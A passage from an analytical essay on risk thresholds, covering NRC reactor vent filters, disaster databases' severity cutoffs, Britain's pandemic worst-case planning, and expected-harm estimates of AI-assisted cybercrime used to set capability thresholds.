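On 19 March 2013 the commissioners ordered the 31 reactors to have vents that work after a meltdown, according to the NRC's *Compliance With Phase 2 of Order EA-13-109* (2015). They also told the staff to start work on a rule about how these reactors should retain radioactive material when venting, but they did not order filters.

The NRC's commissioners voted 4–1 against ordering filters, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*. Three of the four in the majority supported a filtering strategy, but through the slower process of rulemaking. The industry and the NRC's own advisory committee had preferred a performance standard, which the staff thought would work but take too long, according to *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (2012), from Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire.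 The chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, voted for filters and said that a visit to Fukushima had influenced her, according to a news report summarized in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*.

Commissioner Kristine Svinicki opposed the filters. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question*, she thought too many things would have to go wrong before a filter was useful. The article objects that exactly the same things must go wrong before any vent is useful, and that she and the other commissioners had all voted for reliable vents in 2012. This isn't quite right, because the NRC ordered those vents partly to prevent meltdowns. Lowering the pressure lets operators pump in water from low-pressure sources, whereas a filter is useful only if a meltdown happens anyway. The objection works better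 against the vents that the commission ordered in 2013, which also have to survive a meltdown and differ from a filter mainly in price.

In August 2015 the commission voted 3–1, with Jeff Baran dissenting, not to ask for public comment on requiring filters, according to a statement by Senator Edward Markey in Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015). The vote ended work on a rule. NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6* explains that the staff later prepared to close the related question of whether reactors with other types of containment should have reliable vents.

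### Sweden's limit on contaminated ground

Sweden had required filters three decades earlier. According to an OECD report enclosed with *Request for Clarification Related to the AREVA Filtered Containment Venting System* (Salas, 2014), the Swedish parliament wanted plants, after Three Mile Island, to be able to go through a meltdown with no casualties and "only limited ground contamination", however unlikely a meltdown was. A decree of October 1981 required the containment and filter to retain at least 99.9% of each radioactive substance in the core, except noble gases, and every Swedish reactor had to have a venting system by the end of 1988.

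Sweden's release limit also names caesium. This suits a rule about land, because caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, while noble gases disperse without settling on the ground. The limit applies to a meltdown whatever its frequency, but probability still had some influence on the requirements. *Risk analyses of the Ringhals plants* reports that the government set licensing conditions after regulators had reviewed probabilistic studies of the reactors.

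Switzerland set a similar target for radioactive particles, with the stated aim of avoiding long-term land contamination. By the 1990s all nuclear plants in France, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden and Finland had filters, according to Switzerland's answers to questions from the NRC. Japan made them compulsory in 2013, while Mexico followed the American order and left them out.

Under Canada's rules for new plants, a release of more than 100 trillion becquerels of caesium-137 should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years. Like Britain's limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths, this combines size and frequency, but it measures size by caesium released instead of deaths. Canada doesn't explicitly require filters, but all its operators use some form of filter to help meet the rules.

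### Harm, frequency or the price of land?

The type of harm named in the official goal can determine whether the NRC considers cost at all. If a measure is necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, the NRC is not allowed to consider its cost, and the staff don't count economic losses when they judge what is adequate.

These reactors appear to meet the cancer goal easily without filters. A common rule of thumb is one fatal cancer for every 2,000 rem, so 10.2 rem a year causes about 0.005 deaths a year. If a million people live within 50 miles, the average risk is about one in 200 million, 400 times below the limit. People close to the plant face a higher risk, but it would have to be 400 times the average to reach the limit. Sweden's goal included limiting ground contamination, so plants there needed a way to do that even if they already protected people's health.

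Adding land to a cost-benefit analysis makes much less difference than adding it to the goal. Counting property outside the plant raises the filter's benefit from $0.74 million to $1.34 million, still far below its cost of $16.1 million.

The low estimated frequency of accidents has a larger effect. A filter's benefits would equal its cost if core damage happened about 12 times as often as the staff estimated, or once in about 4,200 reactor-years. Experience with these reactors can't rule that out. If all 31 ran for 40 years, the chance of no core damage would be about 98% at the staff's frequency and 78% at ten times that frequency.

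The value placed on contaminated land could also reverse the result. In one of the staff's main simulations, the containment fails, contaminating 72 square kilometres and causing $850 million in property damage. (With no early deaths or injuries, an AI accident of that size would fall below both of California's cutoffs.) At the staff's best-estimate frequency, a filter breaks even if it prevents about $46 billion of harm per accident. Fukushima cost more than that, but three reactors contributed to the damage, and filters would not have prevented all of it. Someone who accepts the staff's frequency could reasonably support filters if they think a typical accident would be like Fukushima, but not if they trust the simulation.

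The safety goals therefore explain only part of the American decision. They did not count the land a filter would protect, but the cost-benefit analysis did, and on the NRC staff's best estimates it still favoured the cheaper vent. Sweden's rule has the opposite weakness. It would still apply if meltdowns happened only once in a billion reactor-years, when a $16 million filter would provide about $67 of benefit on the staff's figures.

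## Disaster statistics that begin at ten deaths

Meltdowns are so rare that regulators have to rely on models. Floods, storms and landslides are common enough for governments to learn from records of past losses, but those records can have severity cutoffs too. A research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium has run EM-DAT, one of the main international disaster databases, since 1988. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, who run the database, report in their description of it, *EM-DAT*, that by August 2024 it held more than 26,700 disasters going back to 1900.

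Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event has to pass at least one of these tests:

- at least ten people dead or missing
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless
- an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance

A flood that kills nobody but leaves 100 people homeless therefore qualifies. A landslide that kills nine people and injures 80 meets neither of the first two criteria, so it would enter the database only if the government declared an emergency or asked for help.

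DesInventar, which began in Latin America in the 1990s, has no minimum severity for recording an event. Governments and researchers use it to record losses in each municipality (Serje, 2010, *Preliminary Extensive Risk Analysis for the Global Assessment Report*). Hurricane Mitch in Honduras is one entry in EM-DAT but many in DesInventar, so the two databases' totals aren't directly comparable.

### 97 disasters or 19,000

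Between 1971 and 2002, EM-DAT recorded 97 disasters in Colombia, while DesInventar recorded more than 19,000, according to In Development's *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*. DesInventar splits large events into local reports, but this explains little of the gap. Serje found an average of 2.05 reports per event across a wider group of countries. At that rate, Colombia would still have over 9,000 events.

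*Impact of extensive disasters* (Browne, 2013) summarizes a study of the Colombian records. Small and moderate disasters killed about 9,500 people over those 32 years and did more than $1.65 billion of damage to houses and crops, 6.7 times the material losses from the 1985 eruption of the Nevado del Ruiz volcano. But the eruption killed about 23,000 people, more than twice as many as the smaller disasters combined.

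Suppose Colombia could have spent the same money on either of two mitigations. Better drains and slopes would have prevented a tenth of the harm from the smaller disasters, saving 950 lives and $165 million. A warning system would have halved the deaths from the eruption, saving about 11,600 lives but no property. Anyone who values a life at more than about $15,500 would choose the warning system, even though the smaller disasters had a larger economic toll. But a planner whose records contained only the eruption would count none of the benefits of better drains and slopes.

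### Few of the deaths, most of the damaged homes

The United Nations has used DesInventar's records to divide losses between frequent small disasters, which it calls "extensive", and rare large ones, which it calls "intensive". UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2011* (2011), published under UNDRR's former name, covers almost 200,000 local reports from 20 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East over 40 years. A report counts as large if it includes at least 25 deaths or 600 destroyed houses. (Serje's background paper gives 30 deaths.)

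| Type of harm | Share from small disasters |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 9.6% |
| Houses destroyed | 20% |
| Damage to schools | 45.2% |
| Houses damaged | 53.9% |
| Damage to health facilities | 55.2% |
| People affected | 80% |
| People injured | 83.1% |

The first two figures are low partly because UNISDR chose a cutoff to capture as many deaths and destroyed houses as possible in as few reports as possible. It acknowledges that any such cutoff is arbitrary. The other rows are more informative because UNISDR did not use them to set the cutoff.

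The share of deaths from small disasters also depends on whether the records include a very large one. Indonesia, with the 2004 tsunami, and Mozambique, with the drought of the early 1980s, account for nearly half of all deaths in the sample. Without those two countries, the small disasters' share could be as high as 18%. Serje attributes 88% of disaster deaths in the United States from 1960 to 2009 to small disasters, because large disasters kill far fewer people there.

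Later UN studies included more countries. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* covers 82 countries and three states, and sets the cutoff between small and large disasters at 30 deaths or 600 destroyed houses. Small disasters account for 14% of deaths and more than 45% of economic loss, compared with 13% and 42% in the 2013 edition. An analysis of 104 countries from 2005 to 2017, reported by PreventionWeb, attributes 68% of economic losses to small and medium disasters, which is apparently a broader category.

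None of these figures measures the share of harm missing from EM-DAT, because some disasters that UNISDR counts as small are still large enough for EM-DAT. In November 2010, a mudslide killed 23 people and destroyed 25 houses in Calle Lajas, Costa Rica. Both numbers are below UNISDR's cutoffs, so the disaster counts as small, but the deaths exceed EM-DAT's threshold of ten.

### The entry rule or weak reporting?

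A disaster can be missing from EM-DAT because it fails all three tests, or because the staff never find enough evidence of it. The UN's 2011 data allow a rough check. The small reports average about one death for every three reports, so most must fall far short of ten deaths. But they cover about 263 million affected people, or nearly 1,360 per report.

Reports with fewer than 100 affected people can account for at most 19 million of that total. The other 244 million people, about 93%, were in places where a single local report already met EM-DAT's second test. If EM-DAT misses many of them, its entry rule is not the main reason. (Some governments may define "affected" more loosely than EM-DAT does, which would weaken this result.)

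The rule matters more for deaths. Delforge and colleagues show that total deaths differ sharply between disasters that killed fewer than ten people, which enter EM-DAT only if they meet another criterion, and those that killed 10 to 19. The rule probably also explains most of the difference in the number of events, since In Development reports that only a small percentage of the local events in DesInventar would qualify for EM-DAT.

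Larger disasters also go unrecorded where reporting is weak. According to EM-DAT's *Specific Biases*, about a third of the 275 heatwaves recorded between 2000 and 2024 were in seven countries, including Japan, India and France, while those in sub-Saharan Africa often go unnoticed. Lowering the cutoff would not add heatwaves whose deaths nobody counted. Among the disasters that are in the database, only about 20% have a figure for economic damage.

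The number of disasters in EM-DAT rose steeply from the 1960s, and Delforge and colleagues cite recent studies that attribute much of the increase to better reporting of events with few deaths. UNISDR found that deaths in small disasters had risen almost fourfold since 1990 in countries with consistent data. It thought better reporting had only a low to moderate influence on such trends in its own records.

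### Why EM-DAT needs a cutoff

EM-DAT adopted its inclusion criteria "for management and operational purposes". Its staff read news and agency reports, choose between conflicting figures, and publish an entry only if it has at least two sources. If every country had Colombia's ratio of about 200 local reports per EM-DAT entry, the database's roughly 17,000 natural disasters would correspond to more than three million local reports. EM-DAT is also short of money because the American government grant that had supported its work for more than 20 years has ended, according to its *2025* (2026).

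A common rule also makes it easier to compare countries. DesInventar's coverage is uneven because it relies on voluntary contributions, so a country that keeps careful records can appear more dangerous than one that keeps none. A minimum size reduces this problem, since even a weak government is more likely to notice a flood that kills 50 people than one that kills two.

A single threshold doesn't suit every hazard. Delforge and colleagues consider ten deaths or 100 affected people too low a threshold to be practical for epidemics, yet it excludes many damaging landslides. EM-DAT leaves out pandemics.

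Removing the ten-death minimum would still leave out some harms, because an event is counted only if someone regards it as a disaster. IIED's *Extensive Risk Thematic Note* points out that a threshold remains between small disasters and most of the everyday hazards that injure people or kill them early.

### Drains, building standards and an empty fund

Incomplete records are likely to distort some kinds of spending more than others. In the UN's 2011 data, small disasters caused 80% of the damage to roads and more than 90% of the damage to water, sewer and power installations. A finance ministry that had records of only the large disasters would miss most of the benefit of better drains. About 90% of deaths were in large disasters, so the ministry would have a much better idea of the value of early warning, which mainly saves lives.

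Large disasters accounted for 80% of the houses destroyed, so records of those disasters support building standards that keep houses standing in an earthquake or cyclone. The records provide less support for cheaper measures, such as raised floors, that prevent repeated flood damage.

Mexico's disaster fund, FONDEN, ran out of money in 2010. UNISDR reports that the fund had a budget of 7 billion pesos for the year, had spent 12 billion by September and expected to need 25 billion. Mexico's catastrophe bond, which pays the government after certain disasters, covered only earthquakes and hurricanes. Most of the costs came from recurring floods and mudslides, so the government had to divert other revenue.

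Better records can change spending. Indonesia's planning agency has used the national loss database to set priorities for poverty programmes, and the country's disaster agency has used it to decide which districts get disaster offices first. UNISDR calls the invisibility of small losses a "major political barrier" to investment, but concedes that revealing them won't automatically lead governments to spend more. In Calle Lajas, a scientific study had identified the landslide risk before the mudslide, but local authorities failed to act because planning was weak, responsibilities were unclear and many households did not want to move.

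### Colombia's losses in layers

Governments can also divide their losses into layers, as insurers do, and deal with each one differently. The cheapest way to handle frequent losses is usually to reduce them and pay for what remains out of the budget. Insurance and loans agreed in advance suit rarer disasters, while the most extreme ones may exceed any affordable cover.

UNISDR's 2011 report applies this to Colombia, where the state may have to pay for damage to public property and to the uninsured homes of poor families. These range from losses of $100,000, which occur about 100 times a year, to losses of $1 billion, which occur at least once every 30 years. The table shows how the government could divide them.

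| Size of loss | Main response | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1.5 billion | reduce losses and pay for the rest from public funds | about $200 million in losses |
| $1.5 billion to $7.6 billion | insurance, reinsurance and standby loans | $30–40 million for insurance |
| Above $7.6 billion | catastrophe bonds where possible, otherwise relief and aid | no estimate |

The upper limit is the loss expected once in 1,500 years. Insuring every loss from the first dollar could cost ten times as much as insuring only those above the retained layer. A drainage programme that cut the retained losses by a fifth would save about $40 million a year, enough to pay for the insurance.

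These figures are rough. UNISDR elsewhere puts Colombia's average annual loss at $490 million, about $250 million more than the first two layers combined. Losses above $7.6 billion are too rare to account for the difference, so the estimates probably cover different sets of losses.

Layering gives a government a reason to look at the whole range of losses, but it is mainly a plan for paying for them. Insurance can pay to rebuild a school, but it doesn't protect the people inside. A government that used the table to rank safety measures would need a separate count of deaths, which in the UN's data come mostly from large disasters.

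Aid is also an unreliable way to pay for the top layer. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, donors pledged almost $6 billion for the first two years, but less than 10% had arrived by August. Haiti's own disaster insurance paid out in full, but the policy covered only $8 million.

The latest edition of the UN report, UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report (GAR) 2025*, argues for more investment in reducing risk. It estimates that disasters cost more than $2.3 trillion a year, including indirect losses and damage to ecosystems. Records of direct damage miss much of that cost, however small the disasters they include.

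UNDRR also reports losses as a share of GDP. In 2023 North America had direct losses of $69.57 billion, or 0.23% of its GDP. The Pacific subregion of Micronesia lost $4.3 billion, or 46.1% of its GDP, which is 200 times North America's share. A cutoff of $5 billion in yearly losses would include North America and leave out Micronesia. The boundaries between layers also have to suit the size of the economy, since the $1.5 billion that Colombia might retain would be about 16% of Micronesia's GDP.

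## Britain's pandemic plans and the single worst-case scenario

Unlike EM-DAT, which records past disasters and omits small ones, Britain's national risk assessment covers possible future disasters. For years it represented each danger by a single scenario. The two scenarios for infectious disease were an influenza pandemic with hundreds of thousands of deaths and an outbreak of a new disease with about 200. Covid-19, a new disease, later killed more than 200,000 people in the country.

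### One point for each risk

The scenarios behind Britain's pandemic plans come from the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document whose public version is the National Risk Register. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) explains the method. The 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks. The government department responsible for each risk wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a subjective choice between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Officials then scored the scenario's likelihood and impact from one to five, with each extra point representing a tenfold increase.

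A single worst-case scenario is one point on the harm distribution, and many exceedance curves can pass through it. If a pandemic that kills 800,000 people once in 200 years is almost the only kind a country faces, the country needs different preparations than if it also faces pandemics that kill 100,000 people every 30 years.

Planners who use a single worst-case scenario can also easily pair its impact with the wrong probability. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018. The briefing put the yearly chance of a pandemic at 3%, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the impact of the worst-case scenario at 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, but 3% was the chance of any pandemic, including milder ones. If one pandemic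 in ten matched the scenario and the others killed 20,000 people each, the average would be about 2,800 deaths a year.

### Two diseases and the gap between them

The table shows the two scenarios in the last three assessments before Covid-19, as Hallett reports them.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | New disease: deaths | New disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
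| 2016 | 750,000 | half the population | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

Neither scenario described a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. By January 2023, when Lord Arbuthnot opened a debate in the House of Lords (2023), Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people. That is about 1,000 times the 2019 figure for a new disease and about a quarter of the figure for influenza. (Arbuthnot compared it with a projection of up to 100 deaths, which his committee took from the public register of 2017.)

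The figures for a new disease came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, in which Britain had one confirmed infection and no deaths. In 2013 the government's expert advisers said another new disease was likely, but warned that they could not estimate its impact. The Department of Health still used SARS as its only model, which Hallett considers a significant error.

The two scenarios also rested on different assumptions about the response. In 2019 the influenza scenario left out all countermeasures, because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. The scenario for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Part of the 4,100-fold difference in deaths therefore came from including a successful response in only one of the scenarios.

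### Eight beds and a plan for mass deaths

Britain's only strategy for a pandemic dated from 2011. Its premise was that stopping a new influenza virus abroad or on arrival would almost certainly be impossible. Officials planned to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their lives and would rely mainly on people following its advice voluntarily.

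A later programme, begun in 2017, took the same approach and covered hospital reorganization, rules for deciding whom to treat, social care, staff absences and the handling of the dead.

England had specialist units and small-scale contact tracing for new diseases. Four new centres for dangerous airborne infections routinely provided two beds each. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the inquiry that his agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. The agency considered a few hundred cases of such a disease "large scale".

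Contact tracing was part of the scenario with 2,000 cases, but the scenario with more than 30 million had no equivalent measure. Hallett found that none of the four nations had held an exercise on mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns.

### Why making a pandemic smaller earned no credit

The influenza scenario fixed the numbers of sick and dead in advance, so planners using it had no reason to value measures that would reduce infections. They could only compare ways of treating the sick and managing the deaths.

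Suppose that a third disease would kill 200,000 people if it spread freely, but that it spreads slowly enough for tracing to work. It arrives once in 50 years, and the influenza pandemic with 820,000 deaths arrives once in 100. The same money can buy extra hospital capacity, which prevents 5% of deaths in either pandemic, or a testing and tracing system, which halves the deaths from the third disease but does nothing against influenza. (All the frequencies and effects are invented.)

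| Mitigation | Influenza deaths avoided per year | Third-disease deaths avoided per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital capacity | 410 | 200 | 610 |
| Testing and tracing | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A planner who looks only at influenza chooses hospital capacity, but testing and tracing prevents more than three times as many deaths in total. It prevents more deaths as long as the third disease occurs at least about once every 220 years. Adding the small outbreak with 200 deaths would hardly change the comparison, even if it happened every ten years.

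The scoring can also hide the benefit of making a pandemic less deadly. The register's present bands class more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic, so a measure that cut a pandemic's deaths from 820,000 to 8,200 wouldn't change its band for deaths. Capping the largest events likewise went undetected under most of the cutoffs in the first section. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the Lords committee, Sam Hilton argued that capped five-point scales play down high-impact risks, and that officials had based the influenza scenario on what was reasonable to plan for, not only on how bad a pandemic could be.

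A fair ranking of risks has to include the harm done by measures that limit the spread of disease. In 2022 a government board observed that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in Britain's GDP between February and April 2020, and that existing risk assessments had not fully examined such measures. Without an estimate of what a lockdown would cost, nobody could work out how much it was worth spending on a testing system that might make one shorter or unnecessary.

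### What the inquiry and earlier critics found

Hallett identified five flaws in the way Britain assessed risk:

- Officials relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza.
- They planned to deal with the effects of disease instead of preventing its spread.
- They paid too little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, could cause others.
- They overlooked long-term risks and many of the people most likely to suffer.
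- They did not connect the assessment closely enough to what the country could actually do.

She concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, which are both coronavirus diseases. She recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk and consider how to prevent emergencies as well as how to handle them.

The government had received much of this advice before. Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to swine flu reported concern that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly effectively for handling emergencies but inconsistently for preventing them.

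The Cabinet Office did not commission an outside review of the method until 2021, when it asked the Royal Academy of Engineering (2023), among other things, what alternatives to the worst-case scenario would add. The academy answered that September that every risk should have a range of scenarios. *Building resilience*, the academy's published account of the lessons, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. In December 2021, the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee found that the government's process was biased against unlikely, high-impact disasters and could create false confidence about which risks to prioritise. The committee preferred general resilience to forecasts of particular events.

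The academy also advised against using likelihood as the main basis for setting priorities, because it is often hard to estimate, and Hallett agreed. This advice goes too far if it means ranking risks by impact alone, which has the same weakness as OpenAI's ranking by potential severity. Giving a range of frequencies, as Kaplan and Garrick do, would deal with the uncertainty without ignoring likelihood.

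The 2014 and 2016 assessments left out any risk with less than a one in 20,000 chance of happening in five years, or about once in 100,000 years. But an event at that limit would have to kill ten million people to cause even 100 expected deaths a year. If officials estimated the chances reasonably well, this cutoff did little harm, and it did not contribute to the neglect of a coronavirus pandemic.

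### How much was the scenario's fault?

The death toll in the influenza scenario was high enough. A country ready for 820,000 deaths should have had enough hospital and social care capacity for a pandemic that killed a quarter as many, even if some of its drugs and vaccines were useless against the new virus.

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organizers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. The government set up a board to fix the problems, but the work fell behind and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Failure to carry out existing plans therefore explains part of the trouble in hospitals and care homes.

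Failure to complete planned work does not explain much of Britain's trouble with testing and tracing, because even perfect execution of the plan would have left the country without a mass testing system. Exercise Cygnus, the government's 2016 rehearsal for a flu pandemic, began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, too late to practise stopping the virus early. In February 2017 ministers agreed that officials should consider more radical ways to control transmission and plan for pandemics with different characteristics, but the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's work plan included neither.

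Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in February 2016, would have helped more. It simulated a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases. Its 12 actions included a plan to expand testing, a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a briefing on how South Korea had handled the disease. Nobody was made responsible for these actions, and the health department completed only some of them. The risk assessments also repeatedly stated that the department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but received none that covered the whole country, and she was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

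The experience of South Korea and Taiwan suggests that even a single scenario might have served Britain well in 2020 if it had described a coronavirus pandemic instead of an influenza pandemic. After MERS, South Korea built a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and Taiwan drew similar lessons from SARS. Both found and isolated Covid-19 cases early. But success in Britain would have been partly luck, since a government that planned only for coronaviruses could do badly against influenza.

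Hancock told the inquiry that choosing influenza was a much smaller error than believing that nothing could stop a pandemic from spreading. He had a reason to blame that doctrine, since he had been in charge of it for 18 months before abandoning it. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought it was also sensible to plan for what to do when all else fails. Hancock is probably right on the main point. Even with a single influenza scenario, officials could still have asked how to halve the number of infections, and some of the answers would have worked against Covid-19. If they had used several scenarios but still believed that spread was unstoppable, they would only have planned to cope with the deaths in each one. Under the 2011 strategy, planners were already supposed to prepare for more than just the reasonable worst case, but this had little effect.

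Planning for a single scenario helped preserve the belief that contact tracing had no role in a large epidemic. If officials had written a scenario for a new disease with millions of cases, they would have had to explain why contact tracing controlled an outbreak of 2,000 cases but had no role in one thousands of times larger. The single scenario was therefore partly responsible for the missing tests and tracers, though less so than the belief itself, and it contributed little to the unfinished work on hospitals and care homes.

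Decisions made during the pandemic also mattered. In the inquiry's second report, summarized in North Edinburgh News' *COVID verdict*, Hallett concluded that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what the four governments did and failed to do. The worst-case scenario may have contributed to those failures. Mark Sedwill, then cabinet secretary, said the government had acted slowly because it concentrated too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

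### The government's defence

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. She said officials used the scenarios to decide what capabilities the country needed, then relied on adapting them quickly to whatever happened. She thought that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too much work, and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity". Experts throughout the West also regarded influenza as the greatest large-scale threat to health, so it was a sensible choice if planners could have only one pandemic scenario.

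Preparing the scenarios took a lot of work. According to the Royal Geographical Society's *Reinsurance approaches to inform the National Security Risk Assessment methodology review*, more than 100 risk owners wrote them, and several groups of scientists and officials then examined them over months. Three scenarios for each of the 130 risks would have meant 390 in all, but the government could have added three for only the ten most serious risks, increasing the existing total by less than a quarter.

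Hammond's point about adaptable capabilities is stronger, and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser when Covid-19 arrived, also thought that general capabilities mattered more than a specific plan for every disease. But the point is a weak defence of using a single scenario, because planners can only discover that a capability is generally useful by testing it against several different events. For example, laboratories that can expand quickly look unnecessary both in an influenza pandemic that nobody expects to contain and in an outbreak of 2,000 cases.

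### Variations in the 2023 register

In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the UK government told the Lords committee that it agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report. It completed a new internal assessment that year and based the 2023 National Risk Register on it. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* shows that reasonable worst-case scenarios, each representing the worst plausible form of a risk, remain the basis of the register. But the register now includes variations of a scenario if they would require different or additional planning, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*. It also separates long-term risks, such as climate change, from sudden emergencies.

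The 2022 internal risk assessment replaced the old pair of disease scenarios with more general ones for pandemics and new infections. Hallett welcomed this but thought the improvements were unfinished. In its response to her report, the UK government said it had reviewed and strengthened the risk assessment and brought in more outside challenge.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that the 2023 pandemic scenario still looked like influenza. The scenario assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5% would die, figures taken from the 2011 strategy. If half of Britain's 67 million people fell ill, 4% would mean about 1.3 million hospital patients. A disease that killed the same share but put 12% in hospital would mean about four million. A health service that had planned for 1.3 million could run out of beds long before such an outbreak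 peaked.

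## AI risks: what estimates of the whole distribution show

People estimating the harm distribution of an AI model have much less history to draw on than Britain's planners, who could study past pandemics. Two studies from the summer of 2026 attempted such estimates, one by multiplying attacks by losses and the other by asking 272 experts.

Koessler and colleagues suggested a way to use such estimates before they are reliable. Analysts would work out how capable a model must be to exceed a chosen risk threshold, and the company would write that level of capability into its framework as a capability threshold. Staff would then test models for that capability and mostly leave the risk estimate out of release decisions.

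Under this proposal, the capability threshold can be no better than the calculation that connects capability to harm, and a risk threshold set at one size of loss covers only one point on the exceedance curve. Anterola and colleagues avoid the single-point problem by using expected harm, which they say Koessler and colleagues also recommend for misuse.

### $500 billion of cybercrime in ten kinds of attack

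Anterola and colleagues apply their three-factor formula to phishing. They multiply 80 million attempts a year by a one-in-ten chance of success and a loss of $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion a year.

The figures for ten kinds of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, which is Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for worldwide security spending. Their estimate includes the cost of defending against attacks but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations.

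The last column of the table shows how much harm Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add each year if the public could use it through an API. Stronger models have followed. The table combines two kinds of attack on large firms.

| Attack | Harm per success | Successes per year without AI | Harm per year without AI | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $10,000 | 8 million | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
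| Common malware | $20,000 | 2 million | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $250,000 | 340,000 | $85 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $550,000 | 100,000 | $55 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $4 million | 37,500 | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended targets through unknown flaws | $50 million | 500 | $25 billion | $0.06 billion |
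| Attacks through a shared supplier | $500 million | 70 | $35 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | $3 billion | 6 | $18 billion | $0.007 billion |
| National-scale attacks | $10 billion | 1.2 | $12 billion | $0.002 billion |
| Total | | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

These rows are enough for a rough exceedance curve. About 10.5 million attacks a year do at least $10,000 of damage and 1.2 do $10 billion, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 1.16. The tail is heavy, but attacks of $1 billion or more account for only 6% of the harm. Even this share may be too high, because the table lists more than one $10 billion attack a year, whereas the NotPetya malware became famous in 2017 for doing roughly that much damage once.

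More than 99.9% of the harm that the model adds in this calculation falls below California's legal cutoff of $1 billion for a single incident, so anyone who judged the model by that cutoff would miss that harm. The model adds $67.9 billion in expected harm a year, but it adds an attack of $1 billion or more only about once in 380 years.

Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly total with $1 billion anyway, though only as an order of magnitude.

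### Which inputs are assumptions?

The $500 billion total and the measure of the model's ability both come from outside the paper. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, while the earlier models that Anterola and colleagues list never did. Anterola and colleagues use Mythos Preview's 60% as the success rate for AI-enabled attacks on large firms.

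The other main inputs are assumptions, including the division of the $500 billion among kinds of attack, the rise of 2% to 20% in the number of attempts, and most of the success rates. Another assumption is that AI gives defenders no help.

The measured ability affects the added harm less than these assumptions do. The added harm would be $49.9 billion if the model never completed the simulated attack and about $80 billion if it always did. A $1 billion benchmark therefore can't help anyone decide how much hacking ability is too much, because a public model with none of the tested ability would already exceed it by a factor of about 50.

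Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold for stronger safeguards: a completion rate on the simulated attack that is reliably above zero. They base it on the change from no completions to some, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. Koessler and colleagues had hoped that risk estimates would determine capability thresholds, but in this case the estimate did not.

The total also depends heavily on other assumptions. The calculation applies higher success rates only to the extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If all attackers in the first five rows had the newcomers' success rates, the added harm would rise by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion. If AI instead helped defenders prevent three-quarters of the added harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

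The 60% success rate is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues made a second estimate by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

### Five ways to release the same model

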